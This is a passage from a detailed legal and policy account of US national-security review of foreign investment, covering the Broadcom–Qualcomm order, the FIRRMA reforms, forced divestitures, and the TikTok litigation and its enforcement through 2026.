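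Roumeliotis (2018) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. has ordered Broadcom to give notice of steps to redomicile*, that the requirement of five business days' notice suggested CFIUS knew Broadcom might contest its jurisdiction. The requirement did not stop Broadcom from redomiciling, but it gave the government time to act first.

The 30-day postponement pushed Qualcomm's vote back to April 5. Broadcom then brought its planned move to the United States forward from May 6 to April 3, according to Tech Monitor. On that schedule, Broadcom would have become a US company two days before the vote.

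Broadcom needed approval for the move from a court in Singapore and from its shareholders. On March 6, it asked CFIUS to waive the notice requirement, then filed papers with the court three hours later, while the committee was still considering the request. On March 8, the committee warned that attending the court hearing on March 9 would also breach the order. Broadcom attended anyway and sent its shareholders the documents for their vote that same day.

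On March 11, the Treasury told Broadcom that these were three violations of the interim order. Broadcom denied any breach, saying it had been open about its plans with the public and the committee since November. The Treasury had the stronger case, because CFIUS had asked for five business days' notice before each step and Broadcom took one of them two days after the order. Broadcom's haste also gave officials a reason to speed up their investigation.

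The Treasury gave the companies until noon on March 12 to send any further information, and warned that it might refer the case to the president. Broadcom's executives met with senior officials that day. Trump prohibited the takeover the same evening, eight days after the Treasury filed its notice.

### What the president prohibited

Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (Federal Register, 2018), contains the usual two findings and does not mention research budgets or 5G. It went further than a normal prohibition in two ways.

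First, Trump disqualified all 15 people listed as potential candidates on Broadcom's proxy card and barred Qualcomm from accepting votes for them. Otherwise, Broadcom might have dropped the merger but still won control of the board, and friendly directors could have sold it the company later. The ban applied to the candidates personally, whatever their nationality. The president in effect decided who could not sit on an American company's board, leaving shareholders able to vote only for the existing management's candidates.

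Second, Trump prohibited any "substantially equivalent" merger, acquisition or takeover, direct or indirect, and any arrangement designed to evade the order. Debevoise's *President Trump Bars Broadcom's Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm* (2018) noted that the prohibition applied whether or not Broadcom moved to the United States. The order names Broadcom's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as its Singapore parent, and it has no end date. An American Broadcom would therefore remain barred from buying Qualcomm under a power that covers only foreign buyers. No court has ruled on whether the order could lawfully bind an American Broadcom, because Broadcom did not challenge the order.

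Broadcom would have had a difficult case in court. *Ralls* protects a company that has already acquired property, and Broadcom had not bought Qualcomm. Broadcom had also received an unclassified explanation on March 5 and had a week to answer it. On March 14, it withdrew its offer and its nominees and said it would comply.

### After the order

Qualcomm held its postponed meeting on March 23. *Qualcomm re-elects board of directors with tepid support* (Nellis, 2018) reports that chief executive Steve Mollenkopf and several other directors received only 40 to 50 percent support, although they ran unopposed. Institutional Shareholder Services had urged investors to vote for Broadcom's withdrawn nominees in protest, although those votes would not count. Qualcomm's shares closed that day at $53.66, about a third below Broadcom's last offer. The comparison is a little unfair to the directors because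 part of that offer was in Broadcom stock and the deal might have failed for other reasons. Four months later, Qualcomm gave up its purchase of NXP because China had not approved it.

Broadcom's shareholders approved the move to the United States on the same day as Qualcomm's meeting, and the company completed it in early April. Mnuchin had said that the decision was about this transaction, not about Broadcom in general. The government's later conduct was consistent with that, as Broadcom went on to buy three large American software businesses. It paid about $19 billion for CA Technologies in 2018 and $10.7 billion for Symantec's corporate security business in 2019. In 2023, it completed its purchase of VMware, whose software runs many corporate data centres, in a deal it had announced at about $61 billion.

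No president tried to stop any of these purchases. Broadcom still borrowed heavily to buy American technology companies, a practice the Treasury had treated as a security risk in 2018, but it no longer had a foreign parent.

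## The 2018 reform: minority stakes, mandatory filings and orders to undo finished deals

On August 13, 2018, five months after the Broadcom order, Senator Cornyn's reform bill became law as the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Until then, the committee could review only deals that might give a foreign person control of an American business. FIRRMA let it also review some smaller stakes and purchases of land near military bases and at ports and airports. The law also required companies to report certain deals in advance and directed the committee to look harder for unreported purchases.

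Congress also addressed economic arguments like those the Treasury had made about Qualcomm. FIRRMA includes a statement that the committee should not consider "issues of national interest absent a national security nexus". This probably restrains officials very little, since the Treasury had claimed such a connection between Qualcomm's research budget and defence. The Treasury issued the main regulations in January 2020, in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). One commenter pointed out that they did not define national security, and the department again left the term undefined.

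### Small stakes with special rights

The new power over smaller stakes covers what the regulations call TID businesses, short for technology, infrastructure and data. These companies make critical technologies, do certain work for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about US citizens. According to the definition on FindLaw, the committee can review a non-controlling stake in such a company if the foreign investor gets any of the following:

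- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- a say in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

There is no minimum percentage for a stake to be reviewable. In one example in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a manufacturer of critical technology. The committee can review the stake if the investor may send an observer to board meetings or has a right to be consulted when the manufacturer licenses the technology to others.

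Substantive decisions include pricing, supply arrangements, the research budget and cybersecurity. In a Treasury Department example, an investor holds 4 percent of a company that runs a container terminal at a strategic port. The stake comes under review if the investor has a right to approve the terminal's customers, but not if it only has a right to claim some of the terminal's tax credits. A venture capital fund that normally asks for an observer seat has to decide whether the seat is worth a possible review.

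A purchase that leaves a foreign investor with no more than 10 percent of the votes is not a control deal, whatever its dollar value, but only if the investor buys solely for passive investment. The investor must have no plan to exercise control, no rights that would give it control, and none of the three rights listed above. It must also act as a passive investor after the purchase.

An investor that buys 7 percent of a company on the stock market and asks for nothing else meets this test, but one that buys 5 percent and gets one of eleven board seats does not. The seat doesn't prove control, but the committee can still review the stake if the target is a TID business. An investor with more than 10 percent doesn't qualify for the exception, though it may still avoid review if it has neither control nor any of the listed rights.

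### Which companies are sensitive

The definition of critical technologies, which CFIUS reproduces in its annual report, relies on existing export controls. It has six categories:

- defence articles and services on the US Munitions List
- items on the Commerce Control List that the government controls under multilateral agreements, or for reasons of regional stability or secret listening
- specially designed nuclear equipment, materials, software and technology
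- nuclear facilities, equipment and material under a separate set of export rules
- certain dangerous biological agents and toxins
- emerging and foundational technologies that the government controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The last category is meant for technologies that are essential to national security but missing from the other five. The statute, as published on FindLaw, requires the president to run a continuing interagency process to identify them. This makes the definition fairly predictable, but a new technology does not count until the government controls its export. An AI developer, for example, makes critical technology only if one of these controls covers something it produces.

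For infrastructure, whether a company is a TID business depends on its function. At a very large oil storage facility, the operator, the firm that guards the gate and the firm that runs the cyber defences are all TID businesses, but the manufacturer of the fence and the seller of the off-the-shelf security software are not.

A company can qualify through personal data if it holds or collects sensitive records, such as financial, health or location data, on more than one million people. The total is counted across categories, so a company with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 qualifies. A company that deletes old records still qualifies if it collected data on more than one million people in the previous 12 months. A mapping start-up with far fewer users can also qualify if it has told investors that it expects to pass one million within two years.

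### When companies must file

The first mandatory filing rule concerns foreign governments. Companies must file if a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in that investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets both thresholds, which include indirect holdings and the holdings of regional and local governments.

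Whether a filing is mandatory can depend on how a foreign government's interest is calculated. Suppose a government owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of an investor that wants 30 percent of an American TID business. The regulation treats a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary, so the government's interest in the investor is 75 percent, rather than the roughly 38 percent found by multiplying the two stakes, and the companies must file. If the holding company owned only 49 percent of the investor, it would not be a parent, so the government's interest would be 36.75 percent and this rule would not require a filing.

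For an investment fund run by a general partner, only the government's interest in the general partner counts, so a state could provide most of a fund's money as a limited partner without triggering this rule. CFIUS can also waive the requirement if the investor has a record of cooperation and no government directs its investments, but it granted no waivers in 2025.

The second rule covers export-controlled technology and sets no minimum percentage for the stake. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, companies must file if the American business would need government authorisation to export its critical technology to the foreign investor and the stake brings either control or one of the three special rights. A 4 percent stake with an observer seat can therefore require a filing, and whether it does may depend on the investor's country.

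The test also covers anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the votes in the investor. Suppose a company from a friendly country buys the American manufacturer outright, and the company could receive the technology without a licence. The companies must still file if a quarter of the buyer's votes are held by a citizen of a country to which exporting the technology requires a licence. Most exceptions in the export rules do not remove this duty, because the companies must judge whether a licence would be required without them.

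An earlier version of this rule, which began as a pilot program in November 2018, used a list of industries. The government replaced the list with the export test in a September 2020 rule (GovInfo). The new test is more precise, but a company may need an export lawyer to find out whether it must report an investment.

Companies must file either a short declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before closing. If the committee responds to a declaration by neither clearing the deal nor requesting a full notice, known as a "shoulder shrug", the companies may close the deal, but without a safe harbor from later review.

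Several groups are exempt from mandatory filing, including funds whose managers are not foreign. But if such a fund gives a foreign limited partner access to an American company's secret technical information, the partner's indirect stake may require a filing. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, 51 were mandatory. CFIUS formally found two failures to file that year and was still investigating other possible failures, including some that companies had reported themselves.

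### Undoing finished purchases

Presidents could undo completed purchases long before 2018, as the MAMCO and Ralls cases show. FIRRMA led the committee to put more staff and money into finding unreported deals. It now learns of them from other agencies, classified reports, commercial databases, the press, members of Congress and public tips. A November 2024 rule also strengthened the committee's power to demand the information it needs to decide whether an unreported deal falls within its jurisdiction, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

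Presidents have prohibited six deals since the reform, and all but the U.S. Steel purchase had closed before the order. One likely reason is that a bidder can avoid an order by withdrawing, while an owner has to find a buyer for the company. The table shows three of these orders and one sale that the committee secured without the president.

| American business | Foreign buyer | Purchase | Decision to undo it | Time to sell |
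|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr, a dating app | Kunlun | 2016, with the rest in 2018 | Agreement, May 2019 | Until June 2020 |
| StayNTouch, hotel software | Beijing Shiji | 2018 | Order, March 2020 | 120 days |
| Jupiter Systems, video display systems | Suirui | 2020 | Order, July 2025 | 120 days, later extended |
| EMCORE's chip business | HieFo | April 2024 | Order, January 2026 | 180 days |

Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought the dating app Grindr in two purchases and did not report either to the committee. The committee later told Kunlun that its ownership was a security risk, and Kunlun agreed to sell. The committee has not publicly explained how it found the deal or what the risk was. It was probably concerned about the app's data, which included users' locations, private messages and HIV status. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to blackmail an official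 or a soldier.

The case shows that the committee can force a sale without a published order. Kunlun sold Grindr to a group of investors for about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid. The committee did not need FIRRMA's new rules on small stakes, because Kunlun had control from the start.

**StayNTouch.** Hotels used StayNTouch's software to check in guests and manage rooms. About a year and a half after Shiji bought the company, Trump ordered Shiji to sell it and to immediately stop using the software to access guests' data, without waiting for the sale. Trump did not say in the order how the government had found the deal. Five months later, another order required ByteDance to undo its purchase of Musical.ly, which became part of the dispute over TikTok.

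HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, paid about $3 million for EMCORE's business making indium phosphide chips, which send and receive signals in fibre-optic networks. The committee took up the deal as a non-notified transaction. The Treasury was concerned that HieFo could gain EMCORE's know-how and divert the supply of chips away from the United States. The president ordered the deal undone 20 months after it closed, despite the low price.

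**Jupiter Systems** makes products that combine many video and data feeds on a wall of screens. Its customers include the US military and operators of critical infrastructure. Suirui bought the company from Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, so both buyer and seller were foreign. The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee asked for a filing in 2024, four years after the purchase. The committee then concluded that a company on a US list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of Suirui's directors.

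Trump's order came more than five years after the purchase. It immediately restricted Suirui's access to Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems and American sites, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Suirui also had to name any proposed buyer to the committee, which had 30 days to object.

The committee extended the deadline twice, but Suirui still had not sold Jupiter when the Justice Department sued in February 2026. It was the department's first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under the statute. Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, and argued that the government had not shown any harm in the years Suirui had owned Jupiter.

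This is a fair objection to the claim that the matter had become urgent. But the president does not have to show past harm, and a hidden weakness in a military display system could go unused for years. On May 26, the district court decided to put Jupiter under a receiver, a manager who answers to the court, while the case continued. The judge accepted that a receiver could disrupt the business, but found that Suirui had had "extensive opportunities to divest".

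### Sorting investors by country

FIRRMA also required the Treasury to limit the new power over small stakes to certain categories of foreign investors. The department exempted qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which it lists as "excepted foreign states". The committee cannot review these investors' non-controlling stakes in TID businesses, but it can still review deals that give them control. They do not have to report such a deal just because it involves export-controlled technology.

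An excepted investor's exemption does not always cover its shareholders. Suppose an excepted investor buys 4 percent of a TID business and shares the business's secret technical information with one of its own shareholders from another country. The committee can then review that shareholder's indirect investment, even if the shareholder owns only 3 percent of the excepted investor.

The Trump administration extended this sorting in the America First Investment Policy of February 21, 2025, which promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and closer scrutiny of Chinese investment. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the faster reviews are for allied investors that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries". An investor from Japan or the Gulf may therefore have to consider how its business in China will affect its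 next American purchase. Dechert warns that some deals may no longer be commercially practical for Chinese-linked investors in strategic sectors.

The policy also asked officials to consider extending review to greenfield investments, in which a foreign company starts a new business instead of buying one. These generally fall outside the committee's power unless they involve sensitive land. A foreign company can also license an American manufacturer's technology, or buy a piece of software but not the rest of the business, without making a control deal. Export controls may still apply, but the committee has no general power over technology transfers.

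To deliver the promised faster reviews, the Treasury began piloting the Known Investor Program in 2025. Investors give the committee detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. In February 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments on a permanent version. It proposed 15 eligibility criteria, covering matters such as an investor's ties to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information, Requests Feedback on CFIUS Known Investor Program*.

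An applicant would also need to have made at least three separate filings in the previous three years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. This would favour large funds that invest often over a smaller company from the same country making its first American purchase. Treasury was expected to publish the final details later in 2026, but in late August the Congressional Research Service still described the program as a proposal. Approved investors would still not be exempt from review, and Cleary Trade Watch expects the statutory deadlines to stay the same (*Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

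## TikTok from the 2020 orders to the Supreme Court

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought the short-video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it with TikTok the next year. CFIUS does not appear to have reviewed the purchase before it closed, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020), a law firm's summary. ByteDance therefore had no protection from a later review when the committee began asking questions in 2019. On August 1, 2020, the committee concluded that TikTok could not resolve its concerns and referred the case to the president. Within two weeks, Trump issued two orders against ByteDance, each under a different law.

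### A ban under emergency powers

Trump issued the first order, *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* (Trump, 2020), on August 6, 2020, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. He relied on a national emergency he had declared in 2019 over technology from foreign adversaries. In a letter to Congress, the White House warned that China could use TikTok's data to track federal employees and gather material for blackmail. It also said that TikTok reportedly censored content about Hong Kong and the Uyghurs and might carry disinformation.

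The order prohibited transactions with ByteDance starting 45 days later and left the Commerce Department to decide which ones. The department listed five types. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that prohibiting all five would effectively ban TikTok in the United States.

On September 27, the day TikTok was due to be removed from app stores, Nichols blocked the removal. He relied on two exceptions in the sanctions law, as Lawfare explained at the time. They bar a president from regulating, even indirectly, "informational materials" such as films, photographs and artworks, or personal communications that transfer nothing of value. A federal court in Pennsylvania also blocked the restrictions. It found that the government's reading of the law ignored the word "indirectly", according to the American Society of International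 Law (ASIL, 2021).

On December 7, Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions. The government said it wanted to stop data, which it defined as text, images, video and audio, from going to China, and to stop propaganda from entering the United States. This weakened its case, because Congress had exempted that kind of traffic from the sanctions law. Nichols also found that the Commerce Department had probably acted unlawfully by failing to consider milder alternatives, according to *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. The government appealed, but President Joe Biden withdrew the order in June 2021.

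### The order to sell

Trump's second order, issued on August 14, came through CFIUS, whose statute has no exception for films or personal messages. *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Federal Register, 2020) gave ByteDance 90 days, with a possible 30 more, to sell every asset, anywhere in the world, that it used to run TikTok in the United States. ByteDance also had to give up the data it had obtained from American users and destroy all copies. CFIUS could object to any buyer, and government employees could inspect TikTok's American offices and systems until the sale was complete.

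This order raised a different legal question because the president's power covers purchases, and ByteDance had bought Musical.ly but developed TikTok itself. Trump connected the two by finding that ByteDance had merged them into a single app. That argument is reasonable for Musical.ly's users and technology, but it is harder to see why buying Musical.ly should oblige ByteDance to sell everything that supports TikTok.

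No court ruled on that question. On November 10, 2020, two days before the deadline, TikTok asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order (TikTok, 2020). ByteDance wanted 30 more days, but the government offered 15 and then let the extension lapse, according to Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban*. Trump had authorised the Attorney General to enforce the order but had not required him to. In February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request so that the Biden administration could review the matter and negotiate a settlement without a sale.

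### Project Texas

The proposed settlement was an unusually large mitigation agreement. TikTok called its plan Project Texas, after the home state of its partner, the American software company Oracle. By TikTok's count, the two sides held at least 14 meetings or calls and exchanged 15 rounds of emails in 2021 and 2022. TikTok sent its last draft in August 2022. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that had decided *Ralls*, described the draft's main terms.

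A new American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the sensitive parts of the business, and the government would have to approve its key managers. The subsidiary could not give ByteDance personal information such as passwords, except under limited-access rules. TikTok could still send ByteDance anything its users had made public and certain "excepted" data, including encrypted phone numbers and email addresses.

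Oracle would store the American data and inspect the source code, including the code that recommends videos. It would finish its first inspection within 180 days. The government could order TikTok to shut down temporarily if it broke the rules on protected data or ran code that Oracle had not reviewed. TikTok called this a "kill switch" and said no CFIUS agreement had ever contained a remedy of that magnitude.

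The government rejected the plan mainly because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance's executives would still direct the American business. Officials also doubted that they or Oracle could detect violations in so much code. They argued that China could exert influence through the app's commercial features even if Oracle checked every line. They considered the shutdown power too narrow because it did not let the government act on its own assessment of the risk.

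One of TikTok's own witnesses supported part of this case by saying that ByteDance would remain "completely in control" of developing the source code. There was less public evidence that ByteDance would cheat. A government witness cited reports in *Forbes* that ByteDance employees had misused American data even after the new subsidiary existed, but the court did not base its decision on those reports.

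The officials ultimately did not trust ByteDance, and a promise of better monitoring could do little to change that. TikTok still carried out parts of the plan on its own, while the administration turned to Congress.

### What Congress enacted in April 2024

A House committee wrote in *House Report 118-417* that existing law did not address a foreign adversary's significant control over a company that operates an app. CFIUS has no acquisition to review when a Chinese company builds an app at home and offers it to Americans.

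The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act applies to an app based on who controls it, regardless of how they gained control. The House passed an earlier version by 352 votes to 65. The final text became law in April 2024 as Division H of *Public Law 118-50*, which also included military aid for Israel.

The Act takes its list of foreign adversaries from an existing defence statute, which names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A president cannot add a fifth country without Congress.

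**The 20 percent test.** A company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if any of three things is true:

- It is a foreign person with its domicile, headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in one of the four countries.
- Foreign persons of that kind together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of either of the above.

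This is much stricter than the CFIUS test, because a 20 percent stake is enough even if the investor stays passive. But whether an individual shareholder counts depends on domicile, not citizenship. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, is a Chinese national who owns 21 percent of the company, and his shares would meet the second test only if he lived permanently in one of the four countries.

Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the Act, which avoided any argument about Zhang's domicile. The Act also covers their subsidiaries and successors that remain under foreign adversary control, and any company that any of these entities owns or controls. It therefore applied to other ByteDance products, such as the video editor CapCut.

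The president can designate another app if a foreign adversary controls the company behind it and the app presents a significant threat to national security. The company must have more than a million monthly users and let them create content and see what others have created. Apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt. A chatbot that only answers its user would probably fall outside this definition, however much personal data it collected. The president must first publish a notice and then, at least 30 days before designating the app, send Congress a public report that describes the threat and the assets the owner would have to sell.

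**App stores and hosts.** The Act makes it unlawful for other companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok through an app store in the United States, or to provide internet hosting for it there. It does not order ByteDance to sell anything. Apple, Google and Oracle would face the penalties, which are up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed or updated the app because of the violation. For all of TikTok's 170 million American users, the penalties could total $850 billion.

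The Attorney General must investigate possible violations and pursue penalties for any that occurred, but cannot use the Act against individual users. ByteDance's one direct duty was to give users a copy of their account data on request before the ban began. If it failed to do so, it risked a penalty of up to $500 for each user affected.

The ban on services to TikTok would begin 270 days after enactment, on January 19, 2025. The president could postpone it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it, and binding legal agreements to complete it. For other apps, the 270 days run from the date the president designates them.

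A sale before or after the deadline lifts the ban if it is a "qualified divestiture," which requires the president to make two determinations through an interagency process. The first is that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app. ByteDance could in principle keep a stake of just under 20 percent, as long as it and other investors from the four countries together held less than 20 percent and did not direct the business.

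The second determination is that, after the sale, the deal rules out "any operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. Congress named cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data as examples. A buyer could not take over the shares and leave ByteDance's engineers to run the feed, which was close to what Project Texas would have allowed.

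Anyone challenging the Act, or a determination under it, had to file directly in the D.C. Circuit. TikTok and ByteDance filed challenges there, as did the group Based Politics and eight people who made videos on the app.

### The appeals court

TikTok mainly argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts review such laws with different levels of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets what people say, the government must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve it almost as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

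The government first argued that the First Amendment did not apply because a foreign company owned TikTok. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in December 2024 because TikTok Inc., which provides the app to Americans, is a California corporation, and choosing which videos to show people is a form of speech. The majority did not decide which level of scrutiny applied, but assumed it was strict scrutiny and upheld the Act.

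The government defended the law by arguing that China might obtain data on tens of millions of Americans and might secretly change what they saw on the app. On data, the judges cited earlier Chinese hacks of a federal personnel agency, a credit-reporting company and a health insurer, as well as Chinese laws that require companies to hand over data. TikTok disputed details, such as how precisely it could locate a user. But its own witnesses said the app would be uncompetitive if it couldn't share data with ByteDance, which made it hard to argue that it shared little.

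Content manipulation was the harder question. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. It relied instead on how ByteDance and TikTok had acted elsewhere in response to Chinese demands to censor content. The majority noted that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction, and it accepted the government's prediction that the company would try to comply if China asked.

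TikTok replied that the government was suppressing propaganda and that Americans have a right to read it. The majority answered that the Act concerned secret control. After a sale, Americans could still post and watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, and the new owner could show them the same mix of videos. The majority also wrote that the First Amendment would bar an American government from controlling a platform in this way, and that a law removing China's control therefore served free speech.

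This answer is more convincing about China's rights than about users' rights. Some users may prefer the videos ByteDance selects for them, and a sale could take that selection away without giving them a say. The creators suggested that the government could require disclosure or publish replies. The judges thought neither would work against manipulation that nobody could detect.

TikTok proposed Project Texas as another less restrictive alternative. The majority declined to overrule officials who had negotiated for two years and found the plan inadequate. It added that a power to shut down a platform would involve the government in the platform's daily operations, which would raise First Amendment problems that a sale would avoid.

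Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He noted that Congress had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912, and that foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights when they act abroad. He also argued that the concern about manipulation did not depend on any particular message. China might, for example, promote anti-Chinese videos to Americans so it could cite their hostility to justify acting against the United States.

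TikTok's other main argument was that the Act was a bill of attainder, a law by which the legislature punishes someone without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. Congress had named only TikTok, so the dispute was over whether the Act punished the company. TikTok compared it to laws that confiscated property or barred people from a profession.

The court replied that a sale is not a confiscation, since the owner gets paid. It considered the Act closer to the rules that keep companies out of certain lines of business, which courts have long allowed. It also reasoned that the Act addressed a future risk rather than condemning past conduct, and that TikTok could end the ban at any time by completing a qualified sale. TikTok said a sale was impossible, but the court blamed this largely on China's export controls on the algorithm. For the same reason, it rejected the claim that the government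 had taken TikTok's property without compensation. TikTok also complained of unequal treatment, but the judges found that it had received more of a hearing than a company the president designates would get.

### The Supreme Court

TikTok went to the Supreme Court on December 16, 2024. President-elect Trump, who had first ordered its sale, asked the justices to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. They heard the case on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the Act on January 17, two days before the ban was due to begin.

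The U.S. Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is narrower than the appeals court's. The justices took up only the free speech claims. They doubted that a rule about who controls a company regulates speech directly, but accepted that an effective ban would burden TikTok's users, so they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

The justices then chose intermediate scrutiny because the Act does not refer to any topic or opinion, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. The government's wish to keep personal data from China is also unrelated to what anyone says on the app. The justices found that the amount of data TikTok held and China's ability to demand it gave Congress a good reason to single out the company, even though singling out one company often suggests hostility to a speaker.

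Under intermediate scrutiny, the data argument was enough to uphold the law. TikTok can collect keystroke patterns and, if a user shares a contact list, the names, photos and job titles of people who have never used the app. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because China had better ways to spy. The justices replied that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction and need not prove that the harm has already happened. TikTok also pointed out that other apps collect as much data, but the Court held that Congress need not address a whole problem at once and that intermediate scrutiny does not require it to choose the least restrictive remedy.

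The Court avoided ruling on the law's aim of preventing content manipulation. TikTok had argued that this motive tainted the whole law, but the justices replied that Congress would have passed the same provisions over data concerns alone. They cited the House report, which was overwhelmingly about data, and noted that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk.

This is the least convincing step in the opinion. The same House report names propaganda and disinformation among the dangers of such apps, and Congress specifically prohibited cooperation on the algorithm. The justices explained that prohibition by noting that ByteDance trains the algorithm in China on American data and had refused to stop. But Congress had separately prohibited data-sharing agreements. Even if a buyer licensed a finished algorithm and sent no data back, which is possible in theory, the Act would still forbid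 it from cooperating with ByteDance to run the algorithm. The government's best answer is that it could not have checked whether data was reaching ByteDance.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with nearly all of the opinion but would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. She wrote that TikTok selects and arranges videos, and that the Act prevents it from working with the partner of its choice.

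Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Newspapers, too, seldom explain how they choose their stories. Gorsuch also seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content, and complained that the Court had only two weeks to decide the case. But he found the government's interest in protecting data compelling, and thought it had tried the alternatives for years before giving up on them. A warning to users, for instance, would not protect the data of people in their contact lists.

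### Divestiture by statute after the ruling

Congress can now require a named company to sell its American business or face a ban when a foreign adversary can use its control of the company to collect sensitive data on a very large scale. Congress does not need a prior acquisition or evidence that the adversary has already misused the data. Both courts relied only on the public evidence, although the government had submitted classified material. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the claim that the Act was a bill of attainder. That ruling matters because the Supreme Court left it alone and every challenge under the Act has to go through the D.C. Circuit.

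It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to other companies. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision and wrote that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. It did not decide whether the First Amendment applies to laws on corporate control, whether fear of manipulation can justify a forced sale, or how to judge a law that has both a speech-related motive and an unrelated one. A foreign-owned company that holds little personal data could therefore still bring a serious challenge.

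Neither court ruled on the president's power to designate other apps, which no president had yet used. They also did not have to consider what would happen if a president chose not to enforce the ban. Trump postponed enforcement on the day he took office, three days after the Supreme Court's ruling.

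## How the TikTok law was carried out, 2025 to 2026

TikTok stopped working in the United States on January 18, 2025, a few hours before the ban began, and disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores. President-elect Trump promised more time, and the service soon came back. On January 20, the day he took office, he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (Trump, 2025) listed that delay and three later ones, and added a fifth.

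| Date of order | Executive order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 14166 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | 14258 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | 14310 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | 14350 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | 14352 | January 23, 2026 |

According to the petition in a later lawsuit, Trump never gave Congress the certification the Act required for its single extension. His orders delayed enforcement but did not change the deadline, so the ban was in force from January 19 while the Justice Department ignored violations. In the first order, he claimed the Act interfered with his constitutional responsibility for national security, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West*.

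The companies that carried TikTok still risked the Act's penalties, because a later president could revoke an order not to prosecute. The Justice Department sent them letters of assurance. When the department released the letters in 2025, the reporter Charlie Savage found that the recipients included Apple, Google, Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty Trust, Fastly, LG Electronics USA, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile. In September of that year, Trump told the Attorney General to write that there had been "no violation of the Act", a stronger statement than a promise not to prosecute.

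Trump suspended the Act for everyone, in advance, for a year. That went beyond leaving some violations unpunished, as every administration does, and beyond a short pause, for which he had a fair case because the ban began the day before he took office. The Act also says the Attorney General "shall" investigate violations, and the Constitution requires a president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had opposed the Act and wanted TikTok to stay online, still called the delays illegal in a letter to Oracle (Markey, 2026).

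Few people could challenge the ban's suspension in court. A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury, and judges seldom let private parties force the government to prosecute someone else. ByteDance, the app stores and most users were better off with the ban suspended. Rival platforms lost a chance to win TikTok's advertisers, but Google, which owns YouTube, had received one of the Justice Department's letters. Trump also directed the Attorney General to resist any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the Act.

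### The joint venture

In the September 25 order, Trump approved a sale whose terms the public had not seen. He found that a "framework agreement" would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the contracts to carry it out. Vice President JD Vance had led the interagency review that the Act requires. The order did not name the buyers, and Markey (2025) complained nearly two months later that the administration had released few details.

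Trump also rewrote his 2020 divestiture order against ByteDance, which had not been revoked. Its prohibition would now lapse if CFIUS signed a mitigation agreement with certain new owners that gave them a financial reason to comply with the security terms.

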